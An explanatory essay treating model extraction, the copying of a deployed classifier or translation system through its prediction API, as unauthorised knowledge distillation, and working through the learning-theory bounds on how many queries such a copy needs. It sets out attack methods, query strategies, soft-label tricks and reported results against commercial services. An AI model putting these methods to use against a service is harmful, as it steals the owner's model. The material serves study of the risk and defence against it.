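# Model extraction as knowledge distillation, and the generalisation bounds that apply to it

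## Copying a model through its answers, and what a generalisation bound says

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model, called the victim, through its public interface. The attacker cannot see the victim's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and usually has none of its training data. But a company that sells predictions has to let customers send inputs and read outputs. With this black-box access, the attacker can record the victim's answers and train a second model, the copy, on them. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) call the two models the target and substitute models in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, and other authors use "oracle" and "piracy model".

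Knowledge distillation is nearly the same as model extraction, but it is done with the owner's consent. A large model, the teacher, labels a set of inputs, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce those labels so that it can do the teacher's job at lower cost. Learning theory offers guarantees about how well a learner does after a given number of examples. If extraction is the same problem as distillation, an owner might be able to use the same guarantees to work out how many answers it is safe to sell.

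### One attack from start to finish

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the modern form of the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, then tried to copy them by querying them. They reproduced a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries and a decision tree (a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests) on BigML with 4,013. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

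The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability. An attacker can reverse that last step to turn each returned probability into a linear equation in the d weights and the constant, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them without any training. For large neural networks, attackers mostly train the copy instead, as in an experiment from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019).

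The attacker begins by choosing inputs. Jagielski and colleagues took about 130,000 photographs, a tenth of the public ImageNet collection, and ignored their labels, since a real attacker's photographs would have none. They sent each photograph to the victim, a 193-million-parameter classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, which returned a probability for each of 1,000 classes. These probabilities are called soft labels, and the top class alone is a hard label. The attacker then trains the copy on the photographs and their soft labels to minimise the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, a penalty that grows when the copy gives low probability to a class that the victim rates highly.

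On test images, the larger of the two copies had the true class among its five best guesses 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels for the same photographs. The victim's answers were therefore slightly better training material than ImageNet's labels, and the attacker didn't pay anyone to label the photographs.

An attacker can send the queries in batches. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the attacker generates queries, sends them, updates the copy, and uses the updated copy to help choose the next batch.

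### Distillation in the same steps

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and colleagues showed in 2006 that one small model could be trained to imitate a large ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and called it distillation. Their method has the same steps as a model extraction attack. They choose a "transfer set" of inputs, which may be the teacher's own training data or unlabelled data, run the teacher on it, record the output probabilities, train the student on them and test the student.

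What they added was a temperature. A network computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, which turns logits of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.006. At T = 5 they become 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the gap between the two less likely classes, which carries information, is now large enough to affect training. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot.

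They describe the training loss in words. As one formula, for a single input, it comes to

L = (1 − λ) · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) ln qᵢ(T)) + λ · (−ln qₖ(1))

Here pᵢ(T) is the teacher's probability for class i at temperature T, qᵢ(T) is the student's, and k is the correct class. The first bracket is the cross-entropy with the teacher's softened answers. The second is the usual penalty for giving the correct class too little probability, at temperature 1. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low value. The gradient of the softened term, which is used to adjust the student's parameters, shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so multiplying by T² keeps the two terms' relative contributions steady when the temperature changes. At very high temperatures, and with logits centred on zero, the softened term pulls the student's logits towards the teacher's, which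 Caruana's group had done directly.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the transfer set. After one correction to its bias against that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Apparently, the teacher's answers about other digits carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

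Distillation often assumes full access to the teacher, including its internal layers. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, only methods in which the student sees just the outputs of an already trained teacher transfer to extraction. For these methods, extraction and distillation use the same computation. An attacker who receives all the probabilities at temperature 1 can raise each to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1, as Jagielski and colleagues did with T = 1.5. This gives exactly the teacher's softened output at temperature T, without access to the logits. If the attacker has no true labels, they set λ to zero.

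### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can succeed in more than one way, and Jagielski and colleagues separate the goals. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the true answer on an input from the task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong, on an input from some chosen distribution. Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Take ten pictures of cats and dogs:

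| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Victim | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Copy | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat |

The copy labels nine of the ten pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. It agrees with the victim only on pictures 5 to 9, so its fidelity is 50%, about what coin flips would achieve. A perfectly faithful copy would have repeated the victim's four mistakes and had an accuracy of 60%.

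The copy in the table would suit someone who wants a free classifier, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the victim, for example by looking for spam that its filter lets through, needs a faithful copy. Accuracy and fidelity can also rank copies differently on real services. When Liang and colleagues attacked Amazon's service for reading emotions from faces, the dataset that gave the highest fidelity also gave the lowest accuracy.

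When judging a copy, the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data resembling the victim's training data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. A copy can do well on one and badly on the other. The most demanding goal is functional equivalence, which means agreeing with the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues argue that training alone cannot achieve this.

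### The simplest generalisation bound

A copy that reproduces every stored answer may have learned the victim's behaviour or only memorised the list. A generalisation bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that error on new inputs exceeds error on the training sample by at most a stated amount. For extraction, the natural measure of error is disagreement with the victim. A limit on disagreement also limits inaccuracy, because the copy can be wrong only where the victim is wrong or where the two differ.

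Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan give a short proof of the most basic bound in their textbook chapter *Machine Learning*. The attacker picks the copy from a hypothesis class H, a finite set of |H| candidate functions. For now, we assume that H contains a perfect match for the victim, which is called the realisable case. The attacker draws n inputs independently from a query distribution, collects the victim's answers and keeps any function in H that reproduces them all. Let ε be the disagreement and δ the chance of failure that the attacker can tolerate.

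Call a function bad if it disagrees with the victim on a share ε or more of inputs. A bad function survives one random query with probability at most 1 − ε. It survives n independent queries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, and the chance that at least one of them survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

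n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many queries, the attacker can have confidence 1 − δ that every function matching all the victim's answers disagrees with the victim on less than a fraction ε of new inputs. The smallest such n is the problem's sample complexity.

Assuming a finite class is not very restrictive in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, often 64, so a model with d parameters is one of at most 2^(64d) functions. A class of 2^10,000 functions therefore corresponds to a tiny model with about 156 parameters. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and dividing their sum by ε gives roughly 138,700 queries. The size of the class accounts for nearly all of them. Cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million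 would add only 184.

For a copy with a million parameters, the same formula gives about 887 million queries. Solving it for the disagreement instead, with the 130,000 queries used in the ImageNet attack, gives an upper bound of 34,000%. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

### When no perfect match exists

An attacker who knows the victim's architecture and gives the copy the same one is in the realisable case automatically, since the victim itself belongs to H. Distillation is rarely so lucky, because the student is smaller by design. Agnostic learning drops the assumption. The learner then aims to come within ε of the best function in H, however good or bad that one is, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that

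n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

queries are enough. With the numbers used above this is about 5.5 million, forty times the realisable figure. The square is the expensive part. In the realisable case a single wrong answer eliminates a candidate. In the agnostic case every candidate makes some mistakes, and the learner has to estimate each one's error rate closely enough to compare them, as a pollster does. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so halving ε takes four times the queries.

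Counting the functions in a class is a crude way to measure it, because many of them may behave almost identically. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexibly a class can label points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them "yes" or "no", some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. For linear classifiers on d features it is d + 1. The VC dimension never exceeds log₂|H| and can be far smaller, and it is often finite even when the class is infinite. It replaces ln|H| in the sample-size formulas, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove the converse, that a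 class of two-way classifiers with infinite VC dimension is not learnable in this sense from any number of examples. They show that the number of parameters is not a reliable measure of VC dimension by constructing a class from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible sets of inputs, whereas Rademacher complexity is calculated for the inputs in the sample. Each input is given a random label, +1 or −1, and the function in H that fits these labels best is found. The fit is then averaged over many random labellings. If the best fit still gets 45% of the labels wrong on average, the complexity is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan show that for two-way classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, true error is at most training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). For 10,000 queries and δ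 = 0.01 the last term is about 0.05, so with at least 99% probability, a copy that reproduced every stored answer would disagree with the victim on at most 15% of new inputs. But a class flexible enough to fit any random labelling has complexity 1, which makes the bound vacuous again. Using random labels can also be too pessimistic if the victim's real answers follow a simple pattern, which motivates measures such as supervision complexity that take the actual training targets into account.

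### What the bounds assume

Multiplying 1 − ε by itself n times is valid only if the queries are independent. In the loop of Liang and colleagues, each batch of queries depends on earlier answers, so the proof no longer justifies this step. If the attacker draws the inputs independently but from several distributions, the realisable bound still holds for the average of those distributions, a result left as an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book.

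The bound applies only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the queries. Some attackers in Oliynyk and colleagues' catalogue have data similar to the victim's, while others query with pictures of unrelated subjects or with no real data. For the second group, a small ε may guarantee close agreement only on images that nobody needs to classify.

The attacker must also receive the victim's real answers. An owner can round the probabilities, return only the top label, or deliberately return some false answers. If the false answers are consistent, the bound still holds, but it applies to agreement with the answers the owner sends rather than with the victim's real answers.

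Finally, the attacker has to fix H before seeing any answers. Trying five architectures of equal size and keeping the best fit means searching a class five times as large, and the realisable bound then requires only about 32 more queries at ε = 0.05. If the attacker keeps redesigning the copy as the answers come in, there is no class fixed in advance whose size can be used in the bound.

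## The view that extraction is distillation without permission

Distillation that uses only the teacher's outputs has the same training objective as extraction, and in both the model being copied serves only to label inputs. Liang and colleagues write out the two versions, in which the developer and the attacker each look for the parameters that minimise the gap between two models' outputs on a set of inputs.

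Theorems about distillation start with a teacher, which is a function from inputs to outputs, and make assumptions about how the inputs are chosen, which functions the student can represent and how to score its errors. They don't assume that the teacher's owner consents. If a proof uses nothing about the teacher except its outputs, it therefore still holds when the owner has forbidden the copying.

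Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, study a distiller that can query a trained predictor at any input but can't see its parameters or training data, and has only fresh unlabelled inputs. Their motive is innocent, since privacy, safety or storage limits may stop an organisation from keeping or sharing old training data. But the set-up is the same as in an extraction attack, so whatever they prove about the student is also true of a stolen copy.

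Researchers state the equivalence in different ways. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, call distillation "a special case of a functionality-targeted Model Extraction problem". They treat extraction as the wider problem because a distiller can also use the teacher's training data, structure and internal activations. A guarantee that assumes only query access therefore applies to both the attacker and the distiller, but one that relies on the distiller's extra access doesn't apply to the attacker. Liang and colleagues make a narrower claim, treating most approximate attacks as distillation but excluding exact extraction, which recovers things like the victim's parameters. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) write in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that the fundamental difference "lies in intent and legitimacy". They add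 that many providers' terms of service prohibit distillation.

Recent papers also use the language and methods of distillation for extraction. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarks for tracing stolen models, builds one of its attacks from the usual distillation loss, without the true labels. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) state the view in their title, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. According to *RAPID* (2026), a paper on defending image generators, "model distillation" is now a common name for model stealing. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared mathematics, though, and Oliynyk and colleagues say only that the two concepts are similar.

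### The copy's error in two parts

If the victim only supplies labels, the copy can make mistakes because the labels are wrong or because it fails to reproduce them. Let v be the victim's error, c the copy's error and d the disagreement between the two models, all on the same distribution of inputs.

As noted earlier, the copy can be wrong only where the victim is wrong or the two differ, so c ≤ v + d. The same reasoning with the models swapped gives v ≤ c + d, or c ≥ v − d. And wherever the two differ, at least one of them must be wrong, so d ≤ v + c, or c ≥ d − v. Putting these together,

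|v − d| ≤ c ≤ v + d

Suppose the victim is wrong on 8 inputs out of 100 and the copy disagrees with it on 12. In the worst case, the victim was right on all 12 of those inputs, and the copy makes 20 mistakes. In the best case, the copy corrects all 8 of the victim's mistakes, but the other 4 disagreements are on inputs the victim got right, so the copy makes 4 mistakes. The copy's error is therefore between 4% and 20%. The cat-and-dog copy described earlier is at the lower limit, since the victim's error was 40%, the disagreement was 50% and the copy's error was 10%.

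The width of the interval is twice the smaller of v and d. If the victim is wrong only 1% of the time and the copy disagrees with it 12% of the time, the copy's error is between 11% and 13%, so accuracy and fidelity are nearly the same measurement. The interval can be wider when the victim is weaker. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier that had an error of 4.25% on small colour photographs, using 4,000 queries and a training method that also guesses labels for images the attacker hasn't queried. The copy disagreed with the victim on 6.01% of test images, which allows an error from 1.76% to 10.26%, and its actual error was 6.71%.

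The attacker cannot change the victim's error v, which the owner fixed before the first query. The disagreement d is the error in an ordinary learning problem whose target is the victim, so the bounds in the previous section apply to it directly. To guarantee a copy with an error of at most 10% from a victim with an error of 8%, the attacker has to bring d down to 2%. For the class of 2^10,000 functions used earlier, and assuming it contains a perfect match, that takes about 347,000 queries at 99% confidence. A target error of 20% would take about 58,000. This upper limit cannot guarantee an error below 8% with any number of queries, because it never falls below v.

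The attacker can also measure d by holding back some of the victim's answers and testing the copy on them. Measuring v requires true labels, which the attacker usually doesn't have. If the victim's known error was measured on one kind of data and the copy will be used on another, the limit needs another term for the difference between the two kinds of data. *Student Surpasses Teacher* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) adds this term.

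### Why soft labels help

The inequality counts only top answers, but distillers prefer to train on the full set of probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can produce a better student.

Suppose a blurry photograph is of a kind that shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. A dataset gives this photograph one label, which is a single draw from those probabilities. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the label is "cat" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when the label is "dog", so its expected loss is 0.64. If a teacher returns the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, the loss computed against them always equals this expected loss instead of varying with the label drawn.

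Menon and colleagues call this ideal the Bayes teacher. They prove that, for any fixed student, replacing single labels with the Bayes teacher's probabilities leaves the expected value of the average loss over N examples unchanged and never increases its variance. The loss varies because inputs differ and because the label for a given input is random, and using the true probabilities removes the second source of variance. The variance stays the same only when the student's loss is the same for every label an input could have, for instance because each input has only one possible label. Lower variance tightens their generalisation bound, whose main term grows with √(V/N), where V is the variance of the losses in the sample.

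They tested this on two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, where the true probabilities are known. Training on the probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy than training on single labels when examples were scarce, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew.

Real victims only estimate the true probabilities. For these, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the loss that the student sees in training and its true expected loss by

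V/N + (K · D)²

where V is now the variance of the loss on a single input under the teacher's probabilities, D is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and K is a constant. More queries shrink V/N but do nothing to D. This is the same division as before, between a part that belongs to the victim and a part that the attacker can buy down.

It also means that the most accurate victim isn't necessarily the best one to learn from. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 8 and 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a simulation, the researchers distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing any of its top answers, and the student's accuracy still fell.

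However, the argument compares a teacher's probabilities with labels drawn at random from the true odds. An attacker usually chooses between the victim's probabilities and its top answers, and the top answer to a given input isn't random. A good victim that returns only top labels will answer "cat" every time for the blurry photograph, so its labels have no randomness to remove. Using top labels does change D, because the answer "cat", read as a probability estimate, means 1 and 0, which is far from 0.7 and 0.3. For an attacker, the case for soft labels therefore depends more on the second term of the bound than on the reduction in variance. If the attacker only wants fidelity, the true odds don't matter, and soft labels help because each answer carries more information about the victim.

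*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the original argument by Menon and colleagues didn't explain why a lower distilled loss should raise accuracy, and credits later work by Yang and colleagues with a justification. In the experiments in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), teachers closer to the true probabilities gave students higher accuracy and steadier training, which supports the link between distilled loss and accuracy.

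Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*. They analyse generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a student that sees only some of the teacher's input features. They prove that training on the teacher's predictions leads to the same final student as training on true labels. Distillation only gets there faster, by removing label noise from each training step, and this advantage grows with the variance of the labels. They conclude that distillation speeds up optimisation but does not improve generalisation.

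I expect this distinction to matter less to an attacker than it sounds, because every step in the paper's main setting uses a fresh example. If each example is a paid query, faster training costs the attacker less. The formula for the remaining noise also fits the equation-solving attack on logistic regression described earlier, because the noise at the solution would be zero if the student could use every feature that the teacher uses.

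### How a copy can beat its victim

The copy's error equals the victim's error, plus the share of inputs on which only the copy is wrong, minus the share on which only the victim is wrong. A copy is therefore more accurate than its victim when it corrects more mistakes than it adds, which a perfectly faithful copy cannot do because it gives the same output as the victim on every input.

Xu and colleagues trained copies that outscored the victim model. They trained the victim to recognise positive and negative opinions in long film reviews, then queried it with other kinds of text and trained the copies on its answers. On short film reviews the victim scored 87.9% and the copy 90.1%. On financial texts the victim scored 74.9% and the copy 83.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.7% of those texts. Xu and colleagues attributed the gain to adaptation, because the copy, unlike the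 victim, had trained on the kind of text used in the test. A copy trained on the answers of two victims scored 91.6% on the short reviews, compared with 91.5% for a model trained on human labels.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) report a smaller effect in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. Some of their copies outscored their victims on unfamiliar text by 0.1 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Wallace and colleagues suspect that distillation acts as a regulariser, meaning that it steers the copy towards simpler functions that don't reproduce all the victim's quirks.

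Dang and colleagues study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and find that a student trained only on its teacher's predictions can do better than the teacher or substantially worse. A weighted average of the two models' predictions is more reliable. If the teacher's mean squared error is 1.00, the student's is 1.10 and the average product of their errors is 0.95, then giving the student a weight of 0.25 lowers the error to 0.9875, even though the student is the worse model. With the best weight, which can be negative, the mixture beats the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. But finding that weight requires a small set of true labels in addition to the teacher's answers, and an attacker using the mixture would have to keep querying the victim for every prediction.

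### Which practical differences change the mathematics

An attacker usually faces constraints that a distiller doesn't. Wallace and colleagues name two: the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data, and most translation services don't return probabilities.

A bound for a fixed teacher doesn't depend on the teacher's training data, so the proof still holds when the attacker has no access to that data. Lacking access may even help. Menon and colleagues assume that teacher and student use separate samples, because a teacher can overfit its training examples and give poor probabilities for them. An attacker who never had the training data normally satisfies this assumption, which a developer breaks by reusing the training set. However, Dang and colleagues note that some earlier distillation guarantees, for retraining on the teacher's own inputs, rely on geometric relations that vanish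 when the inputs are new. Those guarantees don't carry over to extraction.

In practice, extra queries can mostly make up for the missing data. Wallace and colleagues' simulated German–English victim scored 34.6 BLEU. A copy that used the victim's own source sentences scored 34.4, and one that used three times as many sentences from elsewhere scored 33.9. A mismatch between the queries and the inputs that matter changes the mathematics, but a distiller can face the same mismatch.

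An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can face the agnostic case, as distillers with smaller students already do. The bound then takes a different form, and some disagreement with the victim remains however many queries the attacker sends. The practical effect varies. Wallace and colleagues lost only 0.2 BLEU by using a different type of network from the victim's, and Liang and colleagues found that architecture had a limited effect on attacks against commercial services. But when Zhang and colleagues queried a small clothing classifier with white noise, a copy with the victim's architecture reached 62.6% accuracy, while two copies with different architectures reached about 25%.

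The bounds described so far don't depend on initialisation, the choice of parameters from which training starts, because they cover every function in the class however training arrives at it. But initialisation can greatly affect a copy's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 queries to copy an image classifier that was 78.4% accurate. A copy that started from parameters already trained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while the same network with a random start reached 20.1%. A bound that gives both copies the same guarantee can't explain this 58-point gap. A distiller with a randomly initialised student would face the same difficulty.

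Random choices during training also limit fidelity, whether or not the copier has permission. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker the victim's full training set-up on a clothing dataset, and the copies still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images. Matching the random seeds as well raised this to 93.7%.

Whether the answers are soft or hard labels affects which theorems apply. A bound on disagreement needs only top answers, but Menon and colleagues' account of soft labels needs probabilities. Some of the probabilities may be enough. In the ImageNet attack, the smaller of Jagielski and colleagues' copies did slightly better with the victim's top five probabilities (83.0%) than with all 1,000 (82.7%). Hard outputs can also be enough. Wallace and colleagues copied Google's, Bing's and Systran's English–German systems using only translated text, and the copies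 came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text.

The query budget is the sample size n in the generalisation bounds. A distiller can label as many inputs as its computing budget allows, whereas an attacker pays for each answer, though Wallace and colleagues put the cost of the data for their English–German copies at as little as $10. A tight budget changes the mathematics only if it leads the attacker to choose each query based on earlier answers, because the queries are then no longer independent.

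The error inequality covers attackers whose goal is accuracy or fidelity, but not those who want functional equivalence, which allows no disagreement on any input. Jagielski and colleagues show that some two-layer networks can return zero everywhere except on a fraction 1/pᵏ of inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the network's width. With 256 brightness levels per pixel and k = 3, that is one input in about 17 million, and in the worst case the attacker needs on the order of that many queries to find it. A distillation bound that tolerates disagreement on a share ε of inputs can hold even if the copy is wrong on so small a region, so distillation theory doesn't help an attacker who needs functional equivalence.

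## The bounds that carry over from distillation to extraction

In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) derived a distillation bound that depends on the pattern in the victim's answers and on the copy's initialisation, both of which a bound that counts the functions in a class leaves out.

### Supervision complexity

Their bound starts from kernel methods. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method makes a prediction for a new input x by adding up contributions from its training inputs, each scaled by its similarity to x:

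f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

Training sets the weights α. The kernel's scores for all pairs of training inputs form the kernel matrix K. The function's squared norm is αᵀKα, which is large when the function changes sharply between inputs that the kernel scores as similar.

Suppose two inputs have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, so that K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. If the victim answers +1 to both, a copy reproduces these answers with a weight of 2/3 on each input, because each prediction gets 2/3 from the input's own weight and 1/3 from the other's. The squared norm is 1.33. If the victim instead answers +1 to one input and −1 to the other, each input's weight moves the other's prediction in the wrong direction, so the weights have to grow to 2 and −2, and the squared norm rises to 4.

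Harutyunyan and colleagues call this number the supervision complexity of the targets. To reproduce a list of targets Y exactly, the weights must satisfy Kα = Y, which means α = K⁻¹Y. Substituting this into αᵀKα gives

supervision complexity = YᵀK⁻¹Y

For two inputs with similarity s, the complexity is 2/(1 + s) when the answers match and 2/(1 − s) when they are opposite. At s = 0.9 these are about 1.05 and 20, so the complexity is low when near-identical inputs get the same answer and high when they get opposite answers. If s = 1, K has no inverse and the complexity is defined as infinite.

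A neural network doesn't come with a kernel, but its gradients define one. For each input, the gradient lists how much the output would change if each parameter were nudged. The neural tangent kernel multiplies two inputs' gradients together entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is high when a change of parameters that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. If training barely moves the parameters θ from their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

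f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the network before this training and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient. This approximation is a kernel method that uses the neural tangent kernel, and it gets more accurate as networks get wider. The network already produces some output at the start, so the kernel method is fitted to the remainder, Y − f₀(x). The starting parameters therefore affect the complexity through both the kernel and the targets, and the bound can differ between a pretrained copy and a randomly initialised one.

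### The bound, term by term

The main theorem covers two-class problems, with the sign of each target giving the class. The learner draws n examples independently and minimises its average loss plus a penalty proportional to the function's squared norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sign of the resulting function f is wrong on a share of new inputs no larger than

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(sign(Yᵢ) · f(xᵢ)) + 2(√(YᵀK⁻¹Y) + 1) · √Tr(K) / (γn) + 3√(ln(2M₀/δ) / 2n)

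The sum on the left is the margin loss. In it, φ is 1 for a training prediction with the wrong sign, 0 for one that is right by at least a margin γ, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The middle expression is a penalty for complexity, where Tr(K), the trace, is the sum of every training input's similarity to itself. The last expression accounts for the confidence level. In it, M₀ is γ√n/(2√κ) rounded up, where κ is the highest similarity that any input has to itself.

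The proof uses the norm penalty to bound the norm of the trained function. One function that reproduces every target has zero loss and a squared norm of YᵀK⁻¹Y. The trained function can't have a larger norm, because its penalty would then be higher and its loss can't be below zero. So training effectively searches only functions with a norm of at most √(YᵀK⁻¹Y), and the Rademacher complexity of that set is at most this limit times √Tr(K)/n.

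However, this limit depends on the answers, so the class isn't fixed in advance. Harutyunyan and colleagues handle this by applying the bound to every whole-number limit from 1 to M₀ at once and using the smallest one that fits. This puts M₀ inside the logarithm, and rounding the limit up to a whole number adds the 1 next to the square root.

Suppose every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, the attacker sends 10,000 queries, and the copy reproduces answers of +1 and −1 exactly. With γ = 1, the margin loss is zero. If the supervision complexity is 100, the complexity term is 0.22 and the confidence term at δ = 0.01 is 0.06, so the copy disagrees with the victim on at most 28% of new inputs. If different inputs have zero similarity under the kernel, the supervision complexity is 10,000, the complexity term is 2.02 and the bound is vacuous. More queries help only if the supervision complexity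 grows more slowly than the number of queries.

For distillation, the targets are the teacher's soft answers. If the teacher gives the positive class a probability p, the target is 2p − 1, after any adjustment for temperature. Harutyunyan and colleagues then bound the student's error by

student's error ≤ teacher's error + margin loss + complexity price + confidence price

This is the earlier inequality c ≤ v + d, where the theorem bounds the disagreement d. If the victim in the example had an error of 8%, the copy's error would be at most 36%.

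The proof requires that the teacher is fixed before the inputs are drawn, that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution on which the student will be judged, and that the student solves the penalised training problem. An attacker can meet all three requirements without the owner's consent, so the bound carries over to extraction unchanged. It also covers a victim that returns only top answers, because the main theorem accepts targets of +1 and −1.

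### Which victims are easy to copy

According to the bound, a victim is easy to copy if its outputs are similar for inputs that the copy's kernel scores as similar. Ease of copying therefore depends on both models. The same victim can have low complexity for one architecture and high complexity for another, or for the same architecture with a different initialisation. The victim's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network whose outputs follow a pattern that suits the copy's kernel gets a better guarantee than a small one with erratic outputs.

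A high complexity doesn't protect the victim, though, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on disagreement. Harutyunyan and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into two groups and trained a small network to imitate a 56-layer one. At the start of training, the teacher's answers were as complex for the student as random labels, for which the bound never tightens. Yet the student reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when trained on the dataset's own labels. The student's kernel changed as it learned, which the straight-line approximation ignores. Harutyunyan and colleagues also cite earlier work warning that bounds based on a function's norm can fail to explain why kernel methods do well on noisy labels.

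The theory gives another reason why raising the temperature helps. A higher temperature moves the targets towards zero, and halving every target divides the supervision complexity by four. That alone helps little, because the student's outputs also shrink and the margin γ has to shrink with them. But Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the complexity fell even after they corrected for the size of the targets, so the softened targets also suited the student's kernel better. On the full 100-class task, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increased the small student's accuracy from 50.1% to 59.9%. An attacker who receives the victim's probabilities can soften them in the same way.

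The attacker can't copy the other improvement, which requires versions of the teacher saved during its training. The student imitated each version in turn, so it saw simple answers early on and complex ones later. This raised its accuracy by about six points to 66.1%, compared with the teacher's 72.0%. A permitted distiller can have access to the saved versions, but a prediction service normally offers only the finished victim.

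### A version for extraction

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, turned this theory into a bound on extraction. They wanted to let owners judge a model's risk before release without guessing which attack the model will face, so they assumed a very strong attacker. The attacker has all the victim's training inputs but not their labels, knows the architecture and starting parameters, receives full probabilities and can send unlimited queries. They also assumed that both networks are wide enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.

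Because the victim and the copy start from the same parameters, the attacker only has to learn how training changed the victim's outputs. Let Δ be the list of those changes on the N training inputs, C the number of classes and Θ the neural tangent kernel matrix. Their first theorem limits disagreement on new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

(share of training inputs with margin γ or less) + 4C · (ΔᵀΘ⁻¹Δ) · √Tr(Θ) / (γN) + 3√(ln(2M₀/δ) / 2N)

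The margin is the copy's score for the victim's chosen class minus its highest score for any other class. M₀ plays the same role as before, but its formula has 4C in place of 2. The paper's second theorem adds the victim's error to this limit to bound the copy's error, again using c ≤ v + d.

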